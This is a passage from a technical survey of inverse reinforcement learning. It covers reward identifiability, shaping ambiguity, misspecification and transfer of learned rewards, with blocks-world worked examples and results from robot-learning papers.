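If all of these conditions hold, a reward picked from the class should be closer to the true one than a reward picked from all those that fit the demonstrations. Theorems describe exactly which rewards fit, and for a given class we can work out how many of them the class excludes. Whether the class contains the true reward depends on the designer, and we may not be able to tell from the demonstrations if it doesn't.

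### How much behaviour reveals about an unrestricted reward

A reward is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would determine it, apart from differences that don't matter for the purpose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by grouping all rewards that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a use, such as computing an optimal policy, if all rewards in the same group give the same result.

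The size of the groups depends on how the expert chooses actions. An expert who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best, so a group contains every reward with the same optimal actions. A softmax expert reveals more. It makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how large it is. Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution.

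Redistribution affects only rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, and it can give impossible outcomes any reward. Moves in the blocks world always succeed, so the reward for dropping a block could be anything. A robot that sometimes drops blocks would then plan with that arbitrary reward. Writing the reward as $R(s,a)$ rules out redistribution but not shaping.

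Cao and colleagues count what is left. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. These are the values of the states. For any value function $v$ we care to choose, exactly one reward produces both $v$ and the observed policy:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

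where $\lambda$ is the weight that a maximum-entropy expert gives to randomness. In the five-block world, 501 numbers stay free however long we watch.

A deadline can change this. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues study maximum-entropy experts with a fixed number of steps and deterministic action outcomes in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If every state-action pair can lead to every other, then, given enough steps, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the cycle lengths have no common divisor above 1. The blocks world meets this condition because waiting is a cycle of length one. On the last step the expert has no future to consider, so its choices directly reveal differences in immediate reward. Its earlier choices reveal how the rewards of different states compare. The learner has to know the deadline and see how behaviour changes as it approaches.

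The result does not extend to all random environments. Kim and colleagues give the example of a world where every action leads to a uniformly random state. The expert's actions cannot make a rewarding state more likely, so it behaves as if every state were equally good.

### What a lifted class removes

Take the five-block stack task with no deadline, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a softmax expert whose action probabilities we know exactly. Let $T(s)$ be 1 when there is a single tower, which is the true reward, and let $n(s)$ be the number of blocks that rest on another block. Shaping with $n$ as the potential adds

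$$F(s,a) = 0.9\,n(s') - n(s) = -0.1\,n(s) + 0.9\,\text{up}(a) - 0.9\,\text{down}(a)$$

where up is 1 if the action puts a block from the floor on another block, down is 1 for the reverse, and both are otherwise 0. All three terms on the right are lifted features. A class of weighted sums of $T$, $n$, up and down therefore contains $T$ and also $T + cF$ for every number $c$, and the expert's behaviour cannot tell them apart.

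A class of weighted sums still allows a shaping term if it can express $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ for all states and actions. This test gives the following counts for several classes.

| Class of rewards for five uncoloured blocks | Numbers left free |
|---|---|
| Any reward on states and actions | 501 |
| Any such reward that ignores block names | 7 |
| Weighted sums of $T$, $n$, up and down | 1 |
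| Weighted sums of $T$, $n$ and up | 0 |
| Any reward on states alone | 1 (a constant) |

The 7 comes from the wait action, whose reward changes by $-0.1\,\Phi(s)$. If the reward doesn't depend on names, $\Phi$ can't either, so it can depend only on the seven combinations of tower heights.

The last row includes the flat table of 501 entries. A reward that depends only on the state must be the same whether the agent waits or moves, so $\Phi(s')$ must equal $\Phi(s)$ for every move. Moves connect all the arrangements, so $\Phi$ is constant and shaping only adds the same amount everywhere. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for this. A table with no logic therefore has less harmful ambiguity than a lifted class that can refer to actions, as RCSI's trees can. However, the table fails when someone adds a sixth block, so logic is needed to handle that change.

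So the claim that a structured class excludes most of the alternative reward functions is numerically correct. But a logical language still allows the shaping terms built from concepts it can express, and these look the most like real goals.

### When the expert makes no mistakes

An expert who always acts optimally makes no errors whose frequency could help identify the weights, so its behaviour usually only narrows them to a range. In an example with three blocks, the class is $R(s) = w_1 T(s) + w_2 b(s)$, where $b$ is the number of blocks on the floor, and the true weights are (1, 0). Solving the Bellman equation with $\gamma = 0.9$ shows that always building the tower is the only optimal behaviour whenever $w_1 > w_2$ and $w_1 > 2.11\,w_2$. About 45% of all directions for the weight vector satisfy both conditions.

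These rewards agree in the original world but can disagree elsewhere. Glue two of the three blocks to the floor, so that a single tower is impossible, and consider where the agent puts the third:

| Weights ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Original world | Two blocks glued to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | builds the tower | doesn't care |
| (1, 0.4) | builds the tower | puts it on the floor |
| (0, −1) | builds the tower | puts it on a glued block |

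The class here is tiny and contains the true reward, but the demonstrations still don't determine what to do. Optimal behaviour determines the weights up to scale only if the expert is indifferent between actions often enough, and shows this by taking all of the equally good actions.

### Watching the expert in several environments

In the glued world, an expert with the true weights would show that it is indifferent between the two places for the third block. If we saw it use both, we could conclude that $w_2$ is 0, which leaves only the scale of $w_1$ undetermined.

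For maximum-entropy experts, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same reward can be enough to identify that reward up to a constant. The environments must differ sufficiently in their transitions or discount factors.

The five-block world shows why this works. If block a is glued to the floor, "wait" and "put a on b" lead to the same future because nothing moves, so any difference in how often the expert tries them must come from the immediate reward. An expert with the reward $T + F$ would try to put a on b more often than it waits, while one with the reward $T$ would not. A learner in the lifted class, whose reward ignores names, can apply this finding to every block, so one extra environment removes all the shaping ambiguity that the original left. A learner with a table over states and actions has to see each of the five blocks glued down in some environment.

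A second discount factor also works, because a term can be harmless at one discount factor but not at another. Under $T + 3F$, building the tower earns bonuses of 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8, and waiting beside it then incurs a penalty of 0.2 per step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted penalties total −2, so the agent builds the tower. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they total −20, so it leaves every block on the floor.

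A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour by an optimal expert, so *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner return any answer when the expert's true reward is constant. According to Cao and colleagues, this line of work shows that observing the expert in suitably chosen environments identifies any other state-only reward up to scale and an additive constant. All these results require the expert to have the same reward in every environment.

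### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Demonstrations often come from only one environment, and a method then has to choose from the feasible set, which contains every reward that explains the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they make this choice. Some take any member, with no guarantee that it is the right one, some guard against the worst member, and some average over a prior.

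They favour averaging, but show that the obvious prior, in which all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They construct a prior that treats policies evenly and derive a formula for the average reward, or centroid. For an optimal expert, this formula gives 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there.

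If the expert has visited every state, an agent that plans with this reward will copy the expert exactly, even after the dynamics change, because copying earns the maximum reward at every step. RCSI's entropy step could not rule out this reward for copying. Lazzati and Metelli similarly found that an agent tried to replay the demonstrated actions in a gridworld whose arrow actions they had reversed. Even careful averaging produces imitation without structure or extra data, which is a strong argument for adding one or the other. Lazzati and Metelli's method works only in tabular settings, and they leave structural assumptions to future work.

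Averaging inside a small lifted class gives a more useful result. In the three-block example, the middle of the range of directions has $w_2$ at about −1.4 times $w_1$. With two blocks glued down, an agent with these weights puts the third on top of one of them, which is at least a reasonable attempt at stacking. But the average depends on the designer's units, so a uniform prior over weights is no more neutral than one over rewards. If $b$ were the fraction of blocks on the floor, the same calculation would give a ratio of −0.17 in the original units.

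*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators to shrink the feasible set. Each has a declared limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. Every limit is a linear constraint on the reward, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. If the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even though none of them demonstrated it.

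In one test, a 20 × 20 grid had 20 portals, and each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the learned reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards whatever the demonstrators did often, including their detours. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model learned from their tool calls. The model preferred correct answers to nearly correct ones 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL.

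A constant reward satisfies all of these constraints, so the method chooses the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. The limits must also not be too strict, since a limit that a demonstrator exceeds can exclude the true reward. A weighted sum of lifted features would fit into the same linear constraints, though the experiments used only an unstructured table and a neural network.

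### A missing predicate

Suppose that some blocks are fragile. The expert values building on a sturdy block at 1 and building on a fragile one at −3, relative to leaving the block alone. Each choice is separate and has no later consequences, and the expert follows a softmax with $\alpha = 1$. It therefore builds on sturdy blocks 73.1% of the time and on fragile ones 4.7% of the time. The designer has supplied predicates for colour but none for fragility. In the demonstrations, 80% of the red blocks are fragile and all the blue blocks are sturdy.

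The class allows one value for red blocks and one for blue. The expert builds on red blocks 18.4% of the time (0.8 × 4.7% + 0.2 × 73.1%). Under the softmax model, this corresponds to a value of ln(0.184/0.816) = −1.49.

| Choices about red blocks | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.49 | −1.99 to −0.98 |
| 10,000 | −1.49 | −1.54 to −1.44 |

The learner values every red block at −1.49, but each is worth either 1 or −3, so more data only narrow the estimate around a number that is wrong for all of them. An agent with this reward will not build on sturdy red blocks, and it will build on a fragile blue block as readily as on a sturdy blue one.

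A flat learner with a separate value for each named block would detect that the expert uses some red blocks often and others almost never. The lifted class pools evidence across blocks, which lets it learn from little data but also hides this difference. A designer could catch the problem by checking the predictions for each block.

If every red block in the demonstrations were fragile, that check would find no problem, because "red" and "fragile" would predict the same choices. RCSI's two rules for unstacking were similar in this respect, but its language contained the right rule. Here, new demonstrations with sturdy red blocks would reveal that something was wrong, but the learner could not represent the cause because its language has no term for "fragile".

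### Wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses

The 18.4% could also mean that the expert dislikes all red blocks and sometimes makes mistakes. We can't tell from a poor fit alone whether the reward class is wrong or the model of the expert's choices is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the choice model still let a learner with unlimited data infer a reward that has the right optimal policies or, under a stricter criterion, ranks all policies correctly.

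- A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee under any misspecification.
- A learner that assumes a softmax over $Q^*$ still gets the optimal policies right if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the expert really follows such a softmax, possibly with a different $\alpha$.
- A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy also ranks all policies correctly if it has only the weight on randomness wrong.
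- None of the three is guaranteed to get even the optimal policies right if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

The result about the discount factor is worrying because researchers usually pick it somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate expected a small error to do only limited damage, since their result required the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) later found that a very wide class of behavioural models cannot guarantee accurate inference even when the errors in the discount factor, the transitions or the observed policy are arbitrarily small.

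Cao and colleagues' equations show what such an error does to a state-only reward. If a maximum-entropy expert uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and the learner assumes 0.9, the learner can fit the behaviour perfectly with

$$R_{\text{learned}}(s) = R_{\text{true}}(s) + \left(\frac{0.99}{0.9} - 1\right) V(s) = R_{\text{true}}(s) + 0.1\,V(s)$$

where $V$ is the expert's value function. The learner mistakes a tenth of each state's long-run value for immediate reward. In the stack task, if we ignore the expert's small amount of randomness, a finished tower is worth 100, a state one move away 99 and a state two moves away about 98. The learned reward therefore pays the agent for getting closer to a tower, which the expert doesn't care about for its own sake.

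A narrower class can prevent this. If $T$ is the only feature, the learner can only get the size of the tower's reward wrong. Adding $n$ as a feature lets it attribute the extra value to $n$ instead. Skalse and Abate note more generally that restricting the reward class leaves their positive results largely intact, while some of the negative ones may disappear. For example, if the reward is non-zero for only a single transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But their analysis of restricted classes assumes that the true reward is in the class, so it does not apply when the class lacks a predicate that the reward depends on.

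### Excluding complicated rewards or making them unlikely

A designer who isn't sure of the class can use a prior that favours simple rewards without forbidding others. Skalse and Abate describe a guarantee for this case. Suppose the true reward is in some set of likely rewards, such as sparse ones, with probability $1-\delta$, and the learner returns a member of that set whenever one fits. If the model of choice is robust for rewards in the set, the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. When nothing in the set fits, the learner can choose a reward outside it, whereas a hard restriction would force it to return the member that fits least badly.

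In the fragile blocks example, suppose the prior favours "all red blocks have the same value" by a million to one over a longer description that gives each named block its correct value. A typical choice about a red block multiplies the odds in favour of the longer description by about 1.23, so roughly 66 choices are enough to overturn the prior. A hard restriction is equivalent to infinite prior odds, so no amount of data can overturn it.

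The prior helps here only because its formulas can refer to individual blocks. A prior over formulas that refer only to colour would also be limited to −1.49. The longer description is a list of exceptions, so it gives no guidance about a new red block until someone adds a predicate for fragility. If all the red blocks in the demonstrations were fragile, both descriptions would fit equally well and the simpler one would keep its million-to-one advantage.

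Most of the methods covered so far combine the two approaches. BNP-FIRL, for example, favors short lists of conjunctions but can build them only from the designer's atoms. GRACE comes closest to a pure preference, since Python can express almost any reward, including one that computes a block's fragility from other facts about the block, if the state records them.

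## Transfer to new objects, dynamics and tasks

The remaining rewards all explain the expert's behaviour, so the choice among them matters little until somebody reuses the reward in a changed setting. Arora and Doshi define generalisation as extrapolation to states and actions missing from the demonstrations, and to new starting states. Researchers who say a reward "generalizes" may mean this or any of four other things, and a structure that helps with one kind of change can be useless for another.

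| What changes | Example in the blocks world | Structure that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The blocks begin in an arrangement that no demonstration passed through | Features that visited and unvisited states share |
| Dynamics | Someone glues a block to the floor | A reward class without shaping terms or rewards for copying the expert |
| Number of objects | A sixth block appears | Quantifiers, counts and terms shared by a class of objects |
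| Combination of properties | All the red blocks were large, and now there is a small one | Separate terms for separate properties |
| Kind of object | A pyramid appears | Predicates about what an object can do, such as "can support a block" |

### New start states

A flexible reward model can fit demonstrations by giving high rewards close to them and uninformative ones elsewhere. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found that maximum-entropy methods do this. Their alternative adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations, and it had over twice the success rate of the baselines in difficult generalisation tests on two robot control tasks. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) similarly warns that AIRL's reward may not extend to states unlike the demonstrated ones.

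A rule such as "exactly one block is clear" avoids the problem because it has a definite value in every state. Another option is to add data from related tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, do this with a method called MPG. The robot gets between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the task it has to learn and 200 of each of several related tasks, and then practises in the target environment. Its reward has two parts:

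$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $d$ is a neural network's estimate of how well an action fits the demonstrated task, and $p$ estimates how many steps the agent is from the nearest expert state. The second part is close to potential-based shaping with $-\lambda p$ as the potential, so it mainly guides the agent back to expert states when it has strayed from them.

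Liu and Zhang tested MPG in simulation on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven other manipulation tasks, varying the start positions of the agent or the objects. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. The best of nine baselines, a copied policy pretrained on the related tasks, reached 40.7%, and GAIL reached 35.9%. Compared with the best baseline for each task, MPG's success rate was 24.7 percentage points higher on average.

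Much of this lead depends on the extra data. Without data from the related tasks, MPG did about as well in most environments as it did with the $p$ term alone. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, three simpler methods averaged 70% over five tasks and MPG averaged 85%, but Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage for MPG. The reward also has no relational structure, and it cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch because it develops together with the policy. The results therefore concern new start states within one training run.

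Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, rely on more structure and less data. Their method, FLORA, learns from five demonstrations in three steps:

1. Pretrained vision models find the gripper and the relevant objects in the camera image and track points on them in three dimensions. The method expresses these tracks relative to the objects.
2. GPT-4.1 writes short programs that turn the tracks into a progress score. A numerical optimiser tunes the constants in each program, and the language model revises the programs in light of the results.
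3. The agent receives a yes-or-no success signal plus potential shaping based on the progress score, with extra potential for milestones it has already reached.

Unlike AIRL, FLORA learns only a shaping term and takes the goal from the success signal. Its results therefore test whether guidance towards a known goal transfers.

Xu and colleagues collected demonstrations of eight simulated tasks from a scripted policy, then moved the objects and gripper by 40 cm, rotated the camera by 30°, or changed the objects' colour and size. They used each learned reward to rank successful, partly successful and random trajectories, and computed the correlation with the simulator's ranking. ReWiND, the best baseline on this measure, scores images and was also trained on a large collection of robot data. In the last row, a transformer, a type of neural network, replaces FLORA's program and is trained on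 the same tracks for the same objective.

| Reward | Training conditions | New positions | New viewpoint | New colour and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ReWiND | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Transformer on FLORA's tracks | 0.60 | 0.52 | not tested | not tested |

FLORA and ReWiND have different inputs as well as different kinds of reward, so only the comparison with the transformer isolates the effect of the program. The program's lead over the transformer is 0.20 under training conditions but only 0.05 in new positions, where the transformer's score also follows the progress of successful trajectories more closely (0.96 against 0.85). Xu and colleagues conclude that the program is the decisive factor in preventing memorisation. I think instead that the program mostly helps to recognise failures after training only on successes, and that the object tracks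 account for much of the robustness to new positions.

The demonstrations also have to be varied. On a lever-pulling task, the correlation in new positions was 0.92 when the five demonstrations covered the full range of positions, 0.71 when they covered half of it and 0.17 when they covered an eighth. Under training conditions the correlation stayed near 0.9 regardless of coverage, so a test under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. RCSI likewise needed demonstrations with both four and five blocks before its unstack reward transferred.

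### New dynamics

Observing the expert under two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve ambiguity about the reward that a single environment leaves. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms for choosing among a fixed set of environments when demonstrations are hard to collect, with guarantees on how many demonstrations the algorithms need. Using multiple environments does not require the reward to have any structure, although a lifted reward class can reduce the number of environments needed, as in the glued-block example.

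*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) also uses several environments. A neural network compresses the environments' states into a shared representation, and the reward learned on this representation is meant to transfer to new environments with a similar structure. The method relies on varied training data instead of predicates chosen by a designer.

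A robot's body is part of its dynamics, since it determines what the robot's actions do. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, tested rewards on new bodies with a method called GraphIRL. An object detector draws a box around each object in a video. A network then computes a vector for each object from its own box and its pairings with every other object, and averages these vectors into a description $\psi(o)$ of the scene. Training aligns videos of the same task so that frames at the same stage have similar descriptions. The reward is

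$$r(o) = -\tfrac{1}{c}\,\lVert \psi(o) - g \rVert^2$$

where $g$ represents the final frames of the videos and $c$ is a scaling constant. The method needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, but it assumes that the goal is to reach a scene like the final ones.

In a simulated task, an agent pushes three objects into a goal area with a gripper or with a short, medium or long stick. Kumar and colleagues learned a reward from videos of three of these bodies and trained an agent with the fourth. When they also changed the objects' colours, shapes and sizes, GraphIRL succeeded 58% of the time with the gripper and 99% with the long stick, compared with 35% and 56% for XIRL, which aligns videos in the same way but works directly on images. When only the body changed, the two methods did about equally well. The graph thus helped with the objects' new appearance, but there is no sign that it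 helped with the new dynamics.

For rewards with logical structure, the evidence about transfer to new dynamics still comes from RCSI's test with an immovable block and MEIP's test with changed transition probabilities, both in small simulated worlds.

### More or fewer objects

The case for lifted rewards is strongest when the number of objects changes, but the evidence again comes from small simulations, in which RCSI and MEIP handled more objects than they had trained on. The robot studies provide little evidence about this kind of change because their target tasks keep the number of relevant objects fixed.

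Two details of GraphIRL's design make it harder to apply to new numbers of objects. Each object's input includes its distances to the other objects, so the length of the input depends on how many objects there are. The network also averages over objects, which dilutes the ones that matter. With three objects, each contributes a third of the average, and with six, each contributes a sixth, even if the three new ones are irrelevant. By contrast, the feature "some red block is clear" keeps its value when irrelevant blocks are added. Designers of object-based networks still have to choose whether to average over objects, sum over them or check for a single match.

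### New combinations of known properties

An additive reward can transfer to combinations that the expert never faced because it values each one as the sum of its separate terms. This sum can be wrong, as in the health and wealth example, where an additive reward that fits the other three outcomes values having both at 3 instead of 5.

A more common problem is that two properties always occur together in the demonstrations. If a laptop is always beside a person, a robot that keeps away from both could be avoiding either one. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to resolve this. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and its state is a list of 19 numbers. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of these numbers matter. Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy objective:

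$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - r(s\mid \ell)\big|$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $m_j$ is 1 if entry $j$ matters and 0 otherwise, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to entry $j$. The penalty discourages the reward from changing when an irrelevant number changes.

In simulation, a preference gives each of five features a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which makes 242 possible preferences, excluding all zeros. Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 preferences, adapted the model to 30 others and tested it on new arrangements of objects. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. A baseline that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers outright took 33% more demonstrations and worked badly with GPT-4o's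 masks, probably because the model cannot recover a wrongly deleted number.

When an instruction is vague, such as "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes a clearer instruction. Its proposals were right 76.4% of the time. On unseen preferences, the full method had a 21.4% higher win rate than the baseline with vague instructions.

The methods share a network architecture, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mask fairly well. But the mask adds knowledge, either from GPT-4o or, in a second version, from the researchers' own record of what matters. The gain comes from knowing what to ignore, and the reward is still a neural network without formulas.

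Whether something matters can also depend on the situation. Distance from a stove is important only when the stove is hot. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, handle this with calibrated features. In their experiments, the reward is

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature supplied in advance, such as distance from the stove, and $\phi'_i$ is a small network that adjusts it to the context. To train $\phi'_i$, a person looks at two states and says which one better respects that feature, or that they are equal. Ordinary comparisons between states then determine the weights $\theta_i$. Once the robot knows how heat affects the importance of distance, it can reuse this for a user who makes different trade-offs. The method learns from comparisons, though Forsey-Smerek and colleagues write that it could also use demonstrations.

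Calibrated features were tested with simulated answers on three tabletop tasks, each with ten new sets of trade-offs. The baselines learned a shared representation from the rewards of 10, 25 or 50 simulated users, or from a single reward. Calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than the baselines after 5 to 10 comparisons, and needed a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

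This comparison isolates the effect of structure less well. In the first experiment, only one feature depended on the context, and the method was told which one, so it could use all 100 of its preliminary questions on that feature. Its lead narrowed when all three features depended on the context. The true rewards were also weighted sums of context-adjusted features, which is exactly the form the method assumes. And because training and test states came from the same random sample, the experiment mainly tested new trade-offs.

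### Whether the advantage lasts as data grow

With enough varied data, a learner might handle new combinations without any built-in notion of an object. The most careful test of this uses questions about images and involves no reward or policy. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) compares two representations of an image. DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, produces a dense grid of 256 vectors. An object-centric version compresses these into seven, ideally one for each object and one for the background.

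Kapl and colleagues generated three sets of artificial scenes and reserved for testing 20% of the possible combinations of properties such as shape, size and material. The training images contained many, some or few of the other combinations. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the object-centric version was on the reserved combinations.

| Scenes | Small answering network, many combinations | Small network, few combinations | Larger network, many combinations | Larger network, few combinations |
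|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | +7.0 | +5.6 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | −0.3 | +1.2 | −3.5 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

With the larger network, the object-centric version's advantage disappears when training covers few combinations and reverses when it covers many. The only sizeable exception is its 3-point lead on CLEVRTex with an intermediate number of combinations. The object-centric version also did better with fewer images, and the dense version caught up only with large, varied training sets and a larger network. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of structure, although the object-centric version had some extra training on the benchmark's images.

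If rewards behave similarly, structure should help most when demonstrations are few or similar to one another. MPG's advantage shrinks with 200 demonstrations, which fits this pattern, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on relational rewards. Kapl and colleagues' full training sets each had 40,000 images and about 1.7 million questions, far more than the five demonstrations FLORA uses. A reward model pretrained on large robot data sets might narrow that gap.

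Object structure also does not guarantee transfer. Even a network given the true properties of every object struggled with new combinations when its training covered too few combinations. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024), an object-centric model reconstructed objects in unseen combinations of shape and colour with an error of 9.76, compared with 180.34 for an ordinary model. Errors below 20 are usually invisible. But a classifier trained to identify an object's shape from the vectors of a simplified model failed on unseen combinations of shape and rotation. Most of these experiments used a single training run. A reward function must extract properties from a representation much as a classifier does, so good reconstructions are weak evidence that a reward would transfer.

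### New kinds of object

Suppose a pyramid is added to the blocks. A reward that refers to cube(x) doesn't apply to it. The rule "exactly one object is clear" still works if the robot can detect when a pyramid has nothing on top of it. The rule doesn't need to include the fact that nothing can rest on a pyramid, because the planner gets that constraint from the dynamics. Whether a reward transfers to new kinds of object therefore depends on whether its predicates still make sense for them and whether perception can detect those predicates.

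Kumar and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from videos of people transfer to a robot arm. The videos showed people reaching for a marker, pushing an object and putting an object in a box, with varied objects and positions. The team used the learned rewards to train a robot arm in simulation, then ran the resulting policies on a real arm, with 15 trials per method.

| Task on the real robot | XIRL | Hand-designed reward | GraphIRL |
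|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Reach | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Peg in box | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

GraphIRL's large lead over XIRL is only partly due to the graph. During training in simulation, GraphIRL computed its reward from the simulator's object positions, while XIRL used images that looked very different from the human videos. The hand-designed reward for pushing was also crude, since it measured only the object's distance from the goal and did not reward reaching the object. A fairer test compared the graph network with an ordinary network that received the same object boxes but had no pairwise structure. In simulated pushing, the ordinary network succeeded 61% of the time and the graph network 80%. Pairwise structure therefore seems to help, though this comparison doesn't separately test the effect of changing the kind of object.

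In FLORA's real-robot test, Xu and colleagues learned a reward from five demonstrations of opening a box, then reused it to train a new policy for 30 minutes under each new condition.

| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 10/20 | 20/20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Camera turned by almost 45° | 0/20 | 2/20 | 15/20 |
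| First new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| Second new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 17/20 |

These are the strongest results for reusing a structured reward on a physical robot. However, they depend on a pretrained tracker and a language model, and the real-robot experiments do not separate the effects of these components from that of the program. The new boxes differed in colour, texture and size but had the same hinge, so lifting the lid worked as before. A drawer or a screw-top jar would be a harder test because it opens differently.

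FLORA's progress score may also reflect the route taken in the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues give the example of attaching four table legs, where demonstrations in one order produce a score that discourages other, equally good orders. In theory the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it can still slow learning.

Montero and colleagues' work suggests that a new kind of object should be manageable when its parts are familiar and training covers enough other kinds. They trained a model to redraw twelve shapes, each made of five squares. When three shapes were missing from training, the model's error on them was 2.63, close to the 2.47 when only one was missing. With six missing, the error rose to 6.37. All the shapes consist of the same straight edges and right angles, so the missing ones were new arrangements of familiar parts.

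### Human demonstrators and human preferences

Three of the five main studies of learned rewards in this section involved people, but only one let them express preferences of their own.

| Study | Source of the demonstrations or answers | Who chose the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, sweeping objects | Trained agents | Researchers |
| Kumar and colleagues, robot tasks | People in 616 videos | Researchers |
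| Hwang and colleagues, simulation | Generated trajectories | Researchers |
| Hwang and colleagues, real robot | Two experts, 1,200 demonstrations | Researchers |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, simulation | Simulated answers | Researchers |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, user study | 12 participants | Participants |
| Liu and Zhang | Planners and hard-coded policies | Researchers |
| Xu and colleagues, simulation | Scripted policy | Researchers |
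| Xu and colleagues, real robot | Five demonstrations per task | Researchers |

Human demonstrations of an assigned goal test whether a method can cope with imprecise movements and differences between human and robot bodies. In Hwang and colleagues' robot experiment, for example, experts guided the arm according to an assigned preference. With GPT-4o's masks, the learned reward selected trajectories whose shortfall from the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than the baseline's. This is good evidence that the method tolerates human imprecision, but it can't show whether the five features cover what people care about, because the researchers built the preferences from those features.

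In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' user study, participants taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on its sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove depending on its heat. They answered 100 questions about each feature, then rated versions of the feature trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers. They rated all three above the unadjusted feature, and the ratings levelled off after 50 answers. But they judged one feature at a time on a screen, so the study did not test whether a complete reward transfers to new situations.

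The participants also disagreed with one another. For distance from a person, six of the twelve shared a general pattern, and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven shared a pattern, and the other five each had their own. A robot that applied the most common pattern to everyone would not have suited the remaining participants, however well its reward transferred to new objects.

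## Whether people can understand the recovered reward

Researchers often call structured rewards interpretable, but the word covers at least four different properties:

- Short: the formula has few terms.
- Predictable: someone who reads the formula can tell which situations it rewards.
- Checkable: someone who reads it can find its errors.
- Faithful: its terms correspond to what the demonstrator wanted.

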